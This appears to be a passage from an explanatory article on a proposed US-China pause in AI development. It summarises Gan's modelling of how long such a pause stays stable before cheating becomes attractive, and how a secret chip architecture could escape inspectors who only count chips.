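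Countries would also have to cooperate, or a pause in one could let another overtake it. Kokotajlo and his colleagues propose such an agreement in "AI 2040", a scenario he discussed on a Lawfare podcast. The United States and China would make their AI research highly transparent to each other, which should reduce the fear of a secret breakthrough. In Gan's account of the plan, they would pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume it in 2040, while inspectors counted chips and audited data centres.

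Gan calculates how long such a pause could last before cheating became too attractive. Even if nobody cheats, both countries keep adding chips, so either could advance faster once it broke the agreement. A follower that broke it at the start would need 12 months to catch the paused leader, but one that broke it after two years would need only 5.7. As the pause continues, the leader therefore has less time to notice and respond, and must spend more on monitoring. In Gan's example, the agreement is no longer worth its cost after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months, still well short of the plan's five years. These dates are illustrative because they depend on assumed costs and benefits.

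A secret architecture could shorten the time much further. In Gan's model, a country whose secret design made its chips ten times as effective would do its own research about 3.2 times as fast. Inspectors who only counted chips would see no change. To find the design, they would have to examine training code and experiments, the information each country would least want to show the other.
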